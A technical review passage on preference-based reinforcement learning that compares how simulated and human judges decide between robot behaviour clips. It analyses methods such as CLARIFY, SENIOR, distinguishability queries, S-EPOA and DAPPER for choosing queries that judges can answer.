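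Leaving wrong answers out of a simulation matters because they harm learning more than undecided ones do. Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, which performed fairly well with the Equal and Skip teachers but often poorly with a teacher that flips 10% of its answers, or with one that samples its answers from the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. A learner that learns well from a judge with a step-shaped threshold could therefore still fail with people. Kadokawa and colleagues acknowledge that people will sometimes name the wrong winner where their simulated judge would decline. They report that their method still reached its target with an AI judge whose decided answers were wrong about 15% of the time, even though a statistical test made it abstain on unclear pairs. The simulated teacher in *S-EPOA* gives wrong answers only below the threshold, where it labels pairs at random,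 and it never declines to answer.

A second mismatch is that simulated teachers measure differences in reward, whereas people respond to what they can see. Suppose a running robot's reward stops rising once it reaches a target speed. Two robots above that speed have equal returns, so a simulated teacher calls a tie, but a person can easily see which is faster. *S-EPOA* told judges of a running task that faster was preferable and that they wouldn't know the exact speed threshold, so a judge who followed these instructions would confidently choose the faster robot.

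The formula that Kadokawa and colleagues use has a similar problem. A level robot at 25 cm, the lowest height in the range, has an error of 0.35. The gap between this error and that of a level robot at the ideal 45 cm is below the Large threshold of 0.4, so the simulated judge can't decide between them. A person would almost certainly notice the 20 cm difference. In this task, a difference in height alone never produces an error gap as large as 0.4.

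Adding features makes the simulated judge less sensitive to each one, because the formula divides by the square root of the number of features. The team also tested its method on a walking style with six features, including leg timing and a target height of 55 cm. Under the Medium threshold, the judge could not choose between a robot that meets every target and an otherwise identical one that carries its body at 26 cm. People may well find comparisons harder when they have more features to watch, and Kadokawa and colleagues expect people's thresholds to widen. But the human study covered only two features, so nobody has checked whether the formula widens the threshold by the right amount.

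The most obvious limitation is the small number of judges. Kadokawa and colleagues had five participants, who all decided every query above 0.4, but a sample that small can't rule out much variation. Even if 45% of the population sometimes failed to decide at that level, a random sample of five would include none of them about one time in 20. The researchers also note that discrimination below 0.4 depends on individual ability, so no single threshold will suit every judge.

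### When the threshold exceeds the human range

The right threshold is uncertain, so it helps to know how much its value affects the results. Kadokawa and colleagues varied their simulated judge's threshold from zero to well above any they had seen in people. At each value, they compared their method with a baseline that generates all its queries from a single policy. They counted the queries each method needed to bring the robot's error below 0.02, up to a limit of 2,000, and averaged the counts over five runs.

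Their method needed fewer queries over a wide range of thresholds. Its advantage shrank when the threshold was very low, but remained even at zero, where the judge decides every query. Avoiding undecided answers therefore can't be its only benefit, and the team attributes the remaining advantage to more varied behaviour. As the threshold rose beyond the human range, both methods ran short of pairs that the judge could decide, and eventually their method also failed to learn.

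The scoring formula made failure inevitable. A robot's error is at most 0.71, when its height and tilt are both as far off as the range allows. The gap between two robots can't exceed 0.71 either, so the judge never names a winner if the threshold is above that value. Usable pairs become scarce at much lower thresholds. The table shows the share of pairs the simulated judge would decide if robots were spread evenly over all heights and tilts.

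| Threshold | Share of random pairs with a decided answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 34% |
| 0.3 | 15% |
| 0.4 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.6 | under 0.1% |

At a threshold of 0.4, every usable pair includes a robot with an error of at least 0.4. The judge can never compare two good robots, so the learner has to work out the ideal posture from how good robots compare with bad ones. It can do so if the bad ones err in different directions, such as some too high and others too low. At 0.6, the only usable pairs match a nearly perfect robot with one that is nearly as bad as possible, and an untrained learner has no way to produce a nearly perfect robot.

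## Predicting which pairs a judge can tell apart

A judge with a wide threshold leaves most random pairs undecided, and a learner that ranks pairs by ensemble disagreement can end up with even fewer decided answers. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) describes this problem in training robot policies from people's answers: the pairs that caused the most disagreement among the reward models often looked identical to the people comparing them. The remedy was to let people skip difficult queries and to draw more queries at random. That makes hard queries rarer, but the learner still can't identify an unanswerable query until someone has tried to answer it.

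More recent methods try to use the recorded behaviour to pick pairs the judge can tell apart, before anyone watches them. CLARIFY predicts which pairs these are from the judge's past answers, and SENIOR predicts them from how a robot arm moves. Distinguishability queries instead leave the judge to identify them.

### Learning distances from past answers

CLARIFY, the method that Mu and colleagues tested with their skipping teacher, works on a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. A neural network called an encoder turns each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the segment's position in an abstract space. Training is meant to place two segments far apart if a judge can say which is better, and close together if not. The learner can then use the distance between any two segments to estimate whether a judge would be able to choose between them.

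The ambiguity loss expresses this aim directly:

L_amb = −(average distance over decided pairs) + (average distance over undecided pairs)

Minimising this loss pushes decided pairs apart and pulls undecided pairs together. A separate penalty stops the embeddings from growing much longer than 1, because otherwise the loss could keep falling as decided pairs moved further apart. The encoder must also retain information about what the agent did, because a second network has to reproduce the agent's actions from its states and the embedding.

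The ambiguity loss works badly on its own. It can overfit a small set of answers, and it can collapse, where the encoder maps undecided segments to the same point. With Luce's cups of coffee, the 400 undecided answers about neighbouring cups pull the points for all 401 cups together, and only decided answers about distant cups push them apart.

The loss also does not depend on which segment won. Suppose A beat B and B beat C, and the encoder places all three on a line from −1 to 1. The ambiguity loss is lowest with A and C together at one end and B at the other. The distance between A and C is then zero, so the learner would predict that the judge will struggle to tell them apart, even though they are the best and worst of the three and should be the easiest pair.

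The quadrilateral loss corrects this by considering two decided queries at a time. Let W₁ be the segment that beat L₁, and W₂ the one that beat L₂. Writing d for the distance between two embeddings,

L_quad = average of d(W₁, W₂) + d(L₁, L₂) − d(W₁, L₂) − d(W₂, L₁)

The loss falls when winners are close to winners, losers are close to losers, and each winner is far from the other query's loser. In the example, B is the loser of one query and the winner of the other, so the loss is d(A, B) + d(B, C) − d(A, C). The distance from A to C through B can't be shorter than the direct distance, so the loss is never negative, and it is zero only if B lies on the straight line between A and C.

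| Positions of A, B and C | Ambiguity loss | Quadrilateral loss | Total with weights 0.1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1 | −2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 1, 0, −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The weights in the last column are those that Mu and colleagues used, and with them the correct order has the lower total.

A poor segment that beat a terrible one also counts as a winner. This does little harm if the segments already lie along a line in order of quality, because two queries from opposite ends of the line contribute zero to the loss. The loss therefore doesn't pull the poor winner towards an excellent one.

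Combining queries also produces more training examples. A hundred decided answers can be paired in 4,950 ways, which should reduce overfitting, although the pairs contain no more information than the original answers. In a small demonstration, Mu and colleagues gave 1,000 points random positions in a plane and each a value between 0 and 1, and treated pairs whose values differed by less than 0.3 as ambiguous. Minimising the quadrilateral loss arranged the points in a smooth progression from high values to low ones.

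The paper also proves that an encoder that minimises the ambiguity loss places every decided pair further apart than every undecided one, with a gap between the two groups. The proof assumes that the encoder can adjust one pair without changing the others, which may be impossible when the same segment appears in several queries. A fixed gap is also impossible near a sharp threshold, because a continuous encoder gives almost identical pairs nearly the same distance, even if the judge decides one and skips the other.

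### From distances to queries

CLARIFY takes as its inputs a dataset without rewards, a judge and a query budget. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Ask the judge about a batch of random pairs, 50 in the simulated experiments.
2. Train the encoder on all the answers so far, and the reward models on the decided ones.
3. Measure the embedding distance of each candidate pair, and use rejection sampling to remove most of the pairs that the judge probably can't decide.
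4. From the pairs that remain, ask about those with the highest ensemble disagreement.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.
6. Use the reward models to label the whole dataset with rewards, and train a policy on it.

An undecided answer is therefore never used to train the reward models. It affects only the choice of later queries, as does the second model that Kadokawa and colleagues train.

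The rejection step sorts distances into bins. Let c be the share of past queries in a bin that received a decided answer. The learner gives each bin two scores:

- max(0, 2c − 1), which is zero unless the judge decided more than half of the queries
- c / (1 − c), the odds of a decided answer

It rescales each of the two scores to add up to 1 across the bins, then averages them. Multiplying each bin's average by its share of candidate pairs gives the mix of distances to aim for. The table shows an example with three bins and invented shares.

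| Embedding distance | Past queries decided | Share of candidates | Share after rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 50% | 3% |
| Medium | 60% | 35% | 32% |
| Long | 90% | 15% | 65% |

The discrimination rate would be 45% for pairs drawn at random from these candidates and 78% for the filtered pairs. A third of the filtered pairs still come from the middle bin, which keeps some variety for the disagreement step. The odds have no finite value in a bin where the judge decided every query, so an implementation has to cap or smooth them.

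### How much CLARIFY gains

Mu and colleagues tested CLARIFY on seven tasks with a simulated robot arm and two with simulated legged robots, averaging six runs per task. They mainly compared it with OPRL, which selects queries by ensemble disagreement alone. The figures are success rates in percent for the arm tasks and average returns for cheetah-run and walker-walk. A higher skip rate means a wider threshold. The second column shows how the same policy-training algorithm performs with the true reward.

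| Task | True reward | CLARIFY / OPRL, skip rate 0.5 | CLARIFY / OPRL, skip rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-close | 94.9 | 29.4 / 8.3 | 17.5 / 7.4 |
| Dial-turn | 76.5 | 77.5 / 57.3 | 79.4 / 63.4 |
| Drawer-open | 98.6 | 83.5 / 72.7 | 78.6 / 46.5 |
| Handle-pull-side | 99.3 | 95.0 / 83.9 | 95.0 / 84.0 |
| Hammer | 72.0 | 26.8 / 14.8 | 28.8 / 5.0 |
| Peg-insert-side | 88.4 | 24.3 / 22.0 | 23.0 / 23.8 |
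| Sweep-into | 79.4 | 68.0 / 61.0 | 59.7 / 52.0 |
| Cheetah-run | 607 | 617 / 532 | 593 / 514 |
| Walker-walk | 830 | 796 / 646 | 817 / 664 |

CLARIFY did better than OPRL everywhere except on peg-insert-side at the higher skip rate. It roughly matched training with the true reward on dial-turn and cheetah-run, but stayed far below it on box-close, hammer and peg-insert-side, so asking answerable queries wasn't enough to solve the hard tasks. Some of the gaps between methods are uncertain. OPRL's dial-turn result at a skip rate of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 25 points across runs. Another baseline, LiRE, gets more out of comparisons by arranging segments in ranked lists. On walker-walk at a skip rate of 0.5, its return was within 7 points of CLARIFY's.

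The discrimination rates show that CLARIFY found pairs the teacher could decide. On dial-turn, the teacher decided 76% of CLARIFY's queries, compared with 32% of OPRL's and 47% of those from MR, a plainer baseline. But a high discrimination rate alone doesn't make an agent succeed. On hammer, the teacher decided 50% of MR's queries and only 13% of OPRL's, yet MR succeeded 0.1% of the time and OPRL 14.8%. OPRL did better with about 130 decided answers on pairs the models disagreed about than MR did with 500. Mu and colleagues attribute OPRL's advantage over MR to selection by disagreement, which CLARIFY keeps as its last step.

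Its lead also depended on the number of queries. The next table compares its success rates with those of a baseline the paper labels MR, though MR's figures at 1,000 queries are identical to OPRL's in the main results.

| Queries | Dial-turn: CLARIFY / baseline | Sweep-into: CLARIFY / baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.5 / 49.5 | 54.0 / 49.7 |
| 500 | 77.3 / 50.5 | 68.7 / 56.7 |
| 1,000 | 77.5 / 57.3 | 68.0 / 61.0 |
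| 2,000 | 77.8 / 59.0 | 68.8 / 63.3 |

On dial-turn, CLARIFY did as well with 100 queries as the baseline did with 2,000. Its advantage was greatest at 500 queries on both tasks, and adding more queries after that barely improved its results.

In the trial with human judges on walker-walk, agents trained with CLARIFY's queries reached an average return of 421, against 266 for OPRL. The discrimination rates and label accuracies reported earlier imply that CLARIFY collected about 55 correct and 8 wrong answers per run of 100 queries, while OPRL collected about 36 correct and 18 wrong. CLARIFY's agents had both more correct labels and fewer wrong ones, and the trial can't separate the two effects. A trial with judges other than the paper's authors would be stronger evidence. Both returns are well below those with the simulated teacher, which answered 200 queries without errors.

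Mu and colleagues also tested CLARIFY without one or both of its losses. On sweep-into, it succeeded 68% of the time with both losses, 62% with only the quadrilateral loss and 53% with only the ambiguity loss, though results with the ambiguity loss alone varied widely from run to run. With neither loss, the embedding reflected only how the robot moved, and success fell to 40%, below OPRL's 61%. Evidently, a judge cannot always rank two segments just because the robot moves differently in them. On dial-turn, CLARIFY succeeded 71% of the time with only the quadrilateral loss and 78% with both. The quadrilateral loss uses no undecided answers, so most of the benefit of the trained embedding comes from knowing which segment the judge preferred.

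A variant that chose the distances with the highest share of decided answers did much worse than rejection sampling, scoring 61% on dial-turn and 49% on sweep-into. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that its queries were too similar to one another, which can happen when a learner asks only the easiest questions.

A judge may be unable to choose between two items because they are nearly identical or because each is better in a different way, and the embedding doesn't distinguish these cases. If a judge can't choose between a complete medical answer and a clear one, the ambiguity loss pulls the two together just as it would two near-identical clips. The learner may then infer that anything easy to compare with one is also easy to compare with the other. The simulated teacher never produces cases where competing strengths prevent a choice, and written instructions that rank the criteria,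 like those in the human trial, make them less common.

### Motion as a sign that a pair is comparable

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, avoid the need for past answers by looking only at movement. Reward models may be uncertain about a clip in which a robot arm hardly moves, but such a clip shows a judge little about the task. Two arms that move in much the same way are also hard to compare. The selection method therefore looks for pairs in which both arms move a lot and go in different directions:

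1. Draw pairs of segments at random from the store.
2. Give each pair a motion score, and keep the 30% with the highest scores.
3. Give the remaining pairs a direction score, and ask about those with the lowest scores.

The motion score relies on kernel density estimation, a standard way of measuring how crowded a set of points is. The points here are the positions p₁, …, pₙ of the arm's hand during a segment. The density at a position p is

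f(p) = (1 / nh) · Σ K((p − pᵢ) / h)

where K is a bell curve and the bandwidth h determines how close two positions must be to count as crowded. An arm that stays in one place has a high density everywhere it goes. The motion score of a pair is 1 divided by the sum of these densities over all positions in both segments.

As a simplified case, suppose each segment has 50 positions along a straight line, the bandwidth is 1 cm, and a moving arm covers 1 cm per step. A motionless segment then contributes 19.9 to the sum, and a moving one contributes only 1.0.

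| Pair | Motion score |
|---|---|
| Both arms still | 0.025 |
| One still, one moving | 0.048 |
| Both moving | 0.51 |

The method will rarely select a pair if even one of its segments is motionless. It will therefore rarely ask whether moving is better than staying still, a question most people could answer at a glance and a learner may need answered early.

For the direction score, the method uses principal component analysis to find the line along which the arm's positions vary most in each segment, and represents that line by a unit vector. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, v₀ · v₁, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. But principal component analysis doesn't determine which way the arm moved along the line, so each vector can point either way. Unless the software uses the order of the positions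 to choose the vector's direction, two segments in which the arm moves left can score −1.

Ni and colleagues tested the full system, SENIOR, on six simulated tasks with doors, windows and a handle. SENIOR combines query selection with an exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for visiting places that are common in the preference data but that it has rarely visited lately. They added both to two existing algorithms, PEBBLE and MRN, and averaged the results over five runs. After a million training steps, the average success rate rose from 53% to 86% with PEBBLE and from 54% to 97% with MRN. The best other method, MRN with a different exploration bonus, averaged 70%, though it beat the PEBBLE version of SENIOR on one task, opening a window, by 78% to 68%.

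The MRN version needed 250 answers to succeed almost every time on a door-locking task, where the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Removing either the exploration bonus or the selection method still left it better than plain MRN, which selects by disagreement. Selection helped most with locking the door, and exploration with pressing a handle. Policies trained in simulation also worked on a physical arm. In 20 attempts each, the MRN version opened a door 85% of the time, against 55% for the next best method, and closed a box 60% of the time, against 35%. It tied with another method at 100% on closing a door.

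These results support the selection method, but *SENIOR* doesn't measure whether people find its queries easy. The experiments used an oracle teacher, which always picks the segment with the higher return, however hard the comparison is. The improvement must therefore come from something else, such as showing the reward model more varied movement or more segments in which the arm does something relevant. Success fell sharply when the team made 10% of the teacher's answers wrong, so more accurate labels would also help if people do find these pairs easier to judge.

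Motion is also a poor guide to value in some tasks. If a robot has to hold a door open or keep a tray steady, the best behaviour has the lowest motion score. In delicate work, such as fitting a peg into a hole, success may depend on the last few millimetres, but larger arm movements outweigh these in the score. The position of the hand doesn't show whether it has gripped anything. Early in training, two clips may show the arm flailing in opposite directions, both times far from the handle it should be pressing. A judge can tell those clips apart but may still have no reason to prefer either.

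### Asking which of two pairs is easier

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, let the judge choose which of two comparisons to answer. A distinguishability query shows two pairs of segments, A with B and C with D. The judge says which pair is easier to distinguish and then which segment in that pair is better, without having to choose between the segments in the harder pair.

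If ease reflects the size of the difference in return, the answer also reveals strength of preference. Suppose the judge finds A and B easier, and prefers A. Then

R(A) − R(B) > |R(C) − R(D)|

whereas an ordinary comparison establishes only that R(A) > R(B). Comparisons without errors can determine the order of a set of segments but not the distances between them. For example, three segments worth 0, 1 and 10 produce the same answers as three worth 0, 9 and 10. Asking whether the lower two or the upper two are easier to tell apart separates the cases. With enough such answers, the learner can recover a cardinal utility, a scale on which the sizes of differences mean something and only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary.

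An agent needs that scale when its actions have uncertain results. Suppose it can either get the middle segment for certain or take a gamble, worth 5 on average, with an even chance of getting the best or the worst. It should take the gamble if the middle segment is worth 1 and the certain option if it is worth 9, even though the three segments rank in the same order in both cases.

A learner that uses the Bradley–Terry model can also infer strength of preference, but only from how often the judge makes mistakes. To tell a reward difference of 1 from one of 3 with odds of 20 to 1, the learner needs an average of 11 to 18 answers about the same pair. With a budget of a few hundred queries, it can't ask about many pairs that often.

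However, a distinguishability query requires the judge to watch four clips and make two decisions. It has four possible outcomes, so it can provide at most 2 bits, the same limit as two ordinary queries about the same clips. It is therefore worthwhile only if the judgement of which pair is easier gives the learner more information than the winner of the harder pair would have. That is plausible if one pair is very hard. When two returns differ by only 0.5, a forced choice provides about 0.04 bits to a learner that had no idea which clip was better. But if the judge could have decided both pairs easily, the learner gets the judgement of ease instead of a second good label.

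People may also find a pair easy to compare for reasons other than a large difference in return. If two clips show the same walk but one ends a step further on, the comparison is easy even though the difference in return is small. If one clip is much faster and the other stays much further from obstacles, the comparison may be hard even though the difference in return is large. A learner that treated ease as a measure of strength of preference would wrongly estimate a larger difference in return for the first pair than for the second.

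Choosing these queries is harder than choosing ordinary ones. A thousand segments form about 125 billion pairs of pairs, too many for a learner to score. More informative queries also tend to be harder to answer. If one pair is easy to tell apart and the other is impossible, the judge can easily say which is easier, but the learner could probably have predicted that answer. An answer about two equally hard pairs would be more informative, but the judge may be unable to give one, which is the same problem that arises with ordinary queries. Feng and colleagues developed a selection scheme to better balance how informative a query is against how easy it is to answer.

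*Comparing Comparisons* tests the method on simulated robots learning to move or handle objects, and reports faster learning from fewer answers. The benefit was clearest in classical control, which covers simple physical tasks such as balancing a pole, where strength of preference matters most. It also reports that the questions were easier for people than those of earlier methods. But each query contains twice as many clips, so fewer queries may not mean less work, and viewing time would be a fairer measure.

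The idea has a precedent in classification. *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020) asked annotators which of two images of written characters was easier to label. The annotators' comments suggest that this is easy when only one of the characters is legible. One annotator found the comparison easier than labelling in the first two queries but difficult in the third, as one would expect once the algorithm has separated the easy images from the hard ones.

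*ResponseRank* (2025) groups distinguishability queries with other ways of measuring preference strength that require extra input from the judge: sliders, strength labels, and a method in which users sort items into tiers and state how far apart the tiers are. The paper's own method infers strength from metadata recorded with ordinary answers. Response time is one candidate, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, though a quick answer may also be careless.

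### What each method needs, and how it starts

| | CLARIFY | SENIOR's selection | Distinguishability queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for predicting ease | Past answers | Position and direction of the arm | The judge's own view of two pairs |
| Needed beforehand | A recorded dataset and a first batch of answers | A moving part whose position matters to the task | A reward model that can rank possible queries |
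| Clips per query | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Adapts to the judge | Yes | No | Yes |

CLARIFY has the most difficult start because it selects no queries until the judge has answered a random batch of 50. That batch is 5% of the budget in the arm tasks and 25% in walker-walk, where the simulated teacher answered only 200 queries. How much the learner gets from the batch depends on the judge's threshold. At the discrimination rate of MR's queries on dial-turn, it would yield about 23 decided answers, which form 253 combinations for the quadrilateral loss. If the judge decided only 5% of random pairs, as a simulated judge with the Large threshold in the posture task would, the batch would yield two or three decided answers and at most three combinations. The encoder would then learn almost nothing except which segments to pull together.

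The opposite problem arises if the judge decides nearly every random pair. The learner then has too few undecided answers to tell which distances are risky, so the filter lets almost every pair through and ensemble disagreement determines which ones the judge sees. Disagreement tends to pick hard pairs, so undecided answers should soon accumulate and improve the filter, though the learner uses up some queries before that happens.

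Even a balanced first batch gives rough estimates. If the learner spreads 50 answers over ten bins, each bin has about five. If the judge's true discrimination rate is 60%, about a third of such bins will have mostly undecided answers by chance, and the first of the two bin scores will wrongly be zero. This fits CLARIFY's lead on dial-turn, which was 10 points after 100 queries and 27 after 500.

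SENIOR's selection method works from the first query, but it doesn't adjust when it proposes pairs the judge can't tell apart. For example, it will keep proposing comparisons of arms flailing in opposite directions even if the judge keeps answering "can't decide". Distinguishability queries also work from the first query, and no one has to estimate a threshold because the judge identifies the easier of two pairs each time. But a judge who can't decide on either pair has no good answer, and this may happen often early in training.

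For a robot arm, a learner could use SENIOR's motion and direction scores to choose CLARIFY's first batch, then switch to learned distances once it has enough answers. But a better ranking only reorders the stored pairs, so if the difference between any two recorded segments is within the judge's threshold, none of the three methods can find a pair the judge can tell apart.

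## Training policies whose behaviour is easier to compare

In most preference-based methods, each round of training makes small changes to the policy from the previous round, so the agent's behaviour varies little. Kadokawa and colleagues call this lack of variety "policy bias". As a result, a selection rule can find few pairs that a judge could easily decide between.

Their posture task, in which a four-legged robot should hold its body level at 45 cm, shows how serious the problem can be. Under the Medium threshold, the simulated judge can rank two level robots only if one is at least 17 cm closer to 45 cm than the other. Suppose the robot starts at 65 cm and each update lowers its body by 2 cm. The judge can't rank any two versions of this robot until the ninth update, when it stands at 47 cm, close to the target. But without decided answers, the learner gets no signal to lower the body.

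Too little variety in the agent's behaviour can also keep the judge from seeing better behaviour. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that moves around a two-dimensional plane. After four answers from the judge, the reward model favoured the upper left, which was not the best region. With QPA, an existing method that asks about randomly chosen clips of the agent's recent behaviour, the agent was still stuck there after 20 answers. It never visited a better region, so no query could include a clip from one.

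### Learning distinct skills before asking anything

Mu and colleagues presented S-EPOA at IJCAI in 2025, starting from a result about disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Suppose each model estimates a segment's return with a random error, and these errors are independent and equally large for every segment. Under an approximation, disagreement is then highest when two segments have equal true returns, and it falls as the returns move apart. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the approximation gives a variance of 0.063 for equal returns and 0.022 for a difference of 3.

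The proof shows why disagreement selects segments with similar returns, but the paper concludes that it also selects segments with similar behaviour. That doesn't follow, because the proof assumes that the errors on the two segments are independent, and a reward model makes almost the same error on two near-identical segments.

S-EPOA prepares distinct behaviours before it asks any queries. Its policy takes an extra input z, a list of ten numbers that selects a skill, such as a particular way of moving. During pretraining, the agent earns an artificial reward in each state s:

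r = log q(s | z) − log p(s)

Here q(s | z) is a learned estimate of how common the state is under skill z, and p(s) is how common it is overall. A state that is ten times as common under the current skill as it is overall gets a reward of 2.3, and one that is equally common gets zero. Different values of z therefore learn to produce different movements. PEBBLE's warm-up rewards only visiting a wide variety of states, which a single policy can do even if all its clips look equally erratic.

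Once queries begin, another network, R(z), predicts the return of a whole episode of skill z under the current reward model. The learner scores each candidate pair, whose segments come from skills z₀ and z₁, as follows:

score = (1 + |R(z₀) − R(z₁)|) · (1 + ensemble disagreement)

The difference and the disagreement each range from 0 to 1. A pair with 1 on one measure and 0 on the other scores 2, while a pair with 0.5 on each scores 2.25. The rule therefore favours pairs that are moderately uncertain and moderately distinct over pairs that are extreme in only one respect.

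After each episode, the learner samples 50 skills and the agent continues with the one that has the highest predicted return. In the printed algorithm, the agent collects new experience with this skill alone, so later segments could become alike again once the choice of skill settles.

### How much S-EPOA gains

Mu and colleagues tested S-EPOA on four simulated locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. They compared it with other methods, including PEBBLE and SURF. Like S-EPOA, SURF adds its own labels to pairs when the reward model predicts the winner with high confidence. The simulated teacher picked a random winner whenever the returns of the two whole episodes were close. S-EPOA did better than the other methods on most tasks.

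The table shows how often the teacher could tell the episodes apart at the widest threshold, 0.3. Since a random answer is right half the time, these rates also determine the expected label accuracy.

| Task | Pairs the teacher could tell apart: disagreement / S-EPOA | Expected label accuracy: disagreement / S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 33% / 48% | 66% / 74% |
| Walker, running | 24% / 46% | 62% / 73% |
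| Quadruped, walking | 36% / 38% | 68% / 69% |
| Quadruped, running | 25% / 29% | 63% / 64% |

The improvement is substantial for the cheetah and the walker but tiny for the quadruped. The test also suits S-EPOA, because the teacher can decide a pair when the returns of the whole episodes differ, and S-EPOA looks for skills whose whole-episode returns it expects to differ. A judge who sees only short clips might find the same pairs harder to decide. However, in a small trial with the paper's authors as judges, their answers matched the true reward more often for S-EPOA's queries than for those of three other methods.

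An experiment on the running quadruped separated the effects of the method's two parts. Skill pretraining clearly improved results with either selection rule, and selecting queries by skill improved them further. S-EPOA also learned faster than the other methods when the teacher never made a mistake, so fewer wrong labels can't fully explain its advantage. The variety of behaviour must help the reward model in some other way. The choice of pretraining algorithm mattered little, since two alternatives gave similar results.

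The pretraining took 500,000 to a million steps, while PEBBLE's warm-up in the same experiments took 9,000. These steps need no judge, but they use simulator time, and some of S-EPOA's lead over PEBBLE may come from the extra training.

S-EPOA reached an average return of 444 with 500 queries, about the same as SURF's 438 with 1,000. SURF reached 404 with 500 queries, and with 2,000 queries S-EPOA reached 507 and SURF 488. At equal numbers of queries, the differences were about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller. The arm tasks allowed 30,000 queries, which would take a person about 33 hours to answer at four seconds each, so they are weak evidence about learning from few answers.

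### Training a new policy for every round

DAPPER, the method that Kadokawa and colleagues developed, goes further than S-EPOA and discards the policy after each round. Every query compares two separately trained policies instead of two clips from one policy. A round has four steps:

1. Start a new policy from random parameters and train it until its reward stops improving.
2. Pair it with policies from earlier rounds, record a trajectory from each, and ask the judge ten queries.
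3. Fit the reward model to the decided answers, and fit the second model, D, to all the answers.
4. Add the new policy to the collection.

D estimates the chance that a judge will name a winner between two trajectories. It also helps to train the next policy, whose reward at each step is

r = 0.4 · R_H + 0.6 · R_D

R_H is the learned preference reward. To compute R_D, the learner pairs the new policy's trajectory so far with a trajectory from each earlier policy and averages D over these pairs. If D is accurate and the judge could rank the new policy against eight of ten earlier ones, R_D is 0.8. More than half the weight goes to R_D, which rewards being easy to rank against earlier policies, rather than to R_H, which rewards what the judge prefers.

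A robot could earn R_D by falling over, since most judges can tell a fallen robot from a walking one. The training algorithm therefore also requires the robot to walk forward at about 1 m/s without drifting sideways, turning or colliding with anything. The robot may break each requirement in at most ten of the 128 steps in an episode. Kadokawa and colleagues argue that such basic requirements are easy to write down, so the queries can be used to ask about style.

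### How many queries DAPPER needs

In their main comparison, Kadokawa and colleagues tested DAPPER against SURF and the plain single-policy baseline on the posture task. As in the sensitivity test, the goal was an error below 0.02 within 2,000 queries. For a level robot, that means coming within about 1 cm of the ideal height.

DAPPER had the highest discrimination rate and needed the fewest queries at all three thresholds, though it needed more as the threshold widened. At the Large threshold, neither single-policy method obtained enough decided answers to learn the posture. Overall, the paper reports that DAPPER needs about a tenth as many queries as earlier approaches, but that is still hundreds of queries, which is a lot for a task judged only on height and tilt.

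Two variants help to explain the result. One trains new policies from scratch but leaves out R_D. The other replaces R_D with the average distance between the new policy's features and those of earlier policies, whether or not a judge could rank them. At the Large threshold, only DAPPER and the distance variant produced enough decided answers to get close to the target. According to the paper, "the ablation variant" needed over three times as many queries as DAPPER at this threshold. This is presumably the distance variant, since the other produced too few decided answers, but the paper doesn't specify.

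As printed, the formula for the distance variant starts with a minus sign, which would reward policies for resembling earlier ones. The sign is probably a mistake, because a variant that rewarded resemblance is unlikely to have found enough decidable pairs at the widest threshold.

### Why the discriminator's choice of queries hardly matters

DAPPER also uses D to choose which earlier policies to compare with the new one. The chance of picking a policy is proportional to exp(αD), so a larger α favours policies that should be easy to rank against the new one. Kadokawa and colleagues used the best setting, α = 0.001, in all their experiments.

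With that setting, DAPPER chooses almost uniformly among the earlier policies. The paper defines D as a probability, so the weights lie between 1 and 1.001. Suppose the judge could certainly rank the new policy against half of the earlier ones and certainly could not rank it against the other half. A uniform draw would pick a rankable policy 50% of the time, and DAPPER's rule would do so 50.025% of the time. If D were an unbounded score instead, one policy's score would have to be about 700 higher than another's to make it twice as likely to be picked.

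In the first rounds, the learner has no choice about which policies to compare. It aims to make as close to ten queries as possible for each policy and never compares the same two policies twice, so it has to compare a policy that has ten or fewer predecessors with all of them. This applies to the first 11 policies, which form 55 pairs.

In the team's own tests, larger values of α raised the discrimination rate but made learning worse, because the learner kept picking the same easily ranked policies. Near-uniform sampling worked better. A variant of CLARIFY that always chose the easiest distances had a similar problem.

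The benefit must therefore come mainly from the policies themselves. If robots were spread evenly over all heights and tilts, the full 2,000 queries would yield only about 100 decided answers at the Large threshold. New policies alone would do little better unless they happened to be spread in a way that let the judge decide more pairs. If half the robots were close to the target and the other half had errors well above 0.4, the judge could decide about half of all pairs. R_D pushes the collection towards such a split by rewarding a policy more when its error differs clearly from those of most earlier policies.

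Distance in features is a cruder goal because it rewards the contrast between level robots at 37 and 53 cm, which the judge can't rank. After some undecided answers about such pairs, D can learn that the difference is useless, but only if training lowers D for undecided pairs. For an undecided answer, the printed loss instead raises D with the two trajectories in reverse order, so a model that always outputs 1 would minimise it. The software presumably uses the ordinary cross-entropy with a target of 0 for undecided pairs, or R_D would not have outperformed plain distance.

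Starting from fresh policies probably matters too, since DAPPER kept an advantage in the sensitivity test even when the judge decided every query. The paper doesn't measure how much the restarts add, which would require a variant that kept R_D but continued training the same policy.

### Limits on rewarding difference

Rewarding policies for being easy to rank can conflict with training a good one. Suppose that eight of ten earlier policies are close to the target posture and two have an error of 0.5. At the Medium threshold, the judge can rank a perfect new policy only against the two bad ones, so its R_D is 0.2. The judge can rank a new policy with an error of 0.5 against all eight good ones, so its R_D is 0.8. After weighting, the bad policy gets 0.36 more reward per step from this term. The perfect policy gets a higher total reward only if its preference reward is more than 0.9 higher,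 and comparisons alone don't determine the scale of that reward.

Kadokawa and colleagues acknowledge that too much weight on R_D harms convergence, and 0.6 was the value that worked consistently across thresholds. A designer can also leave R_D out at the end, as the team did when it trained the physical robot's final policy on the preference reward. In the simulated experiments, the team recorded the smallest error that any policy reached, but a user who doesn't know the target can't pick out that policy as easily.

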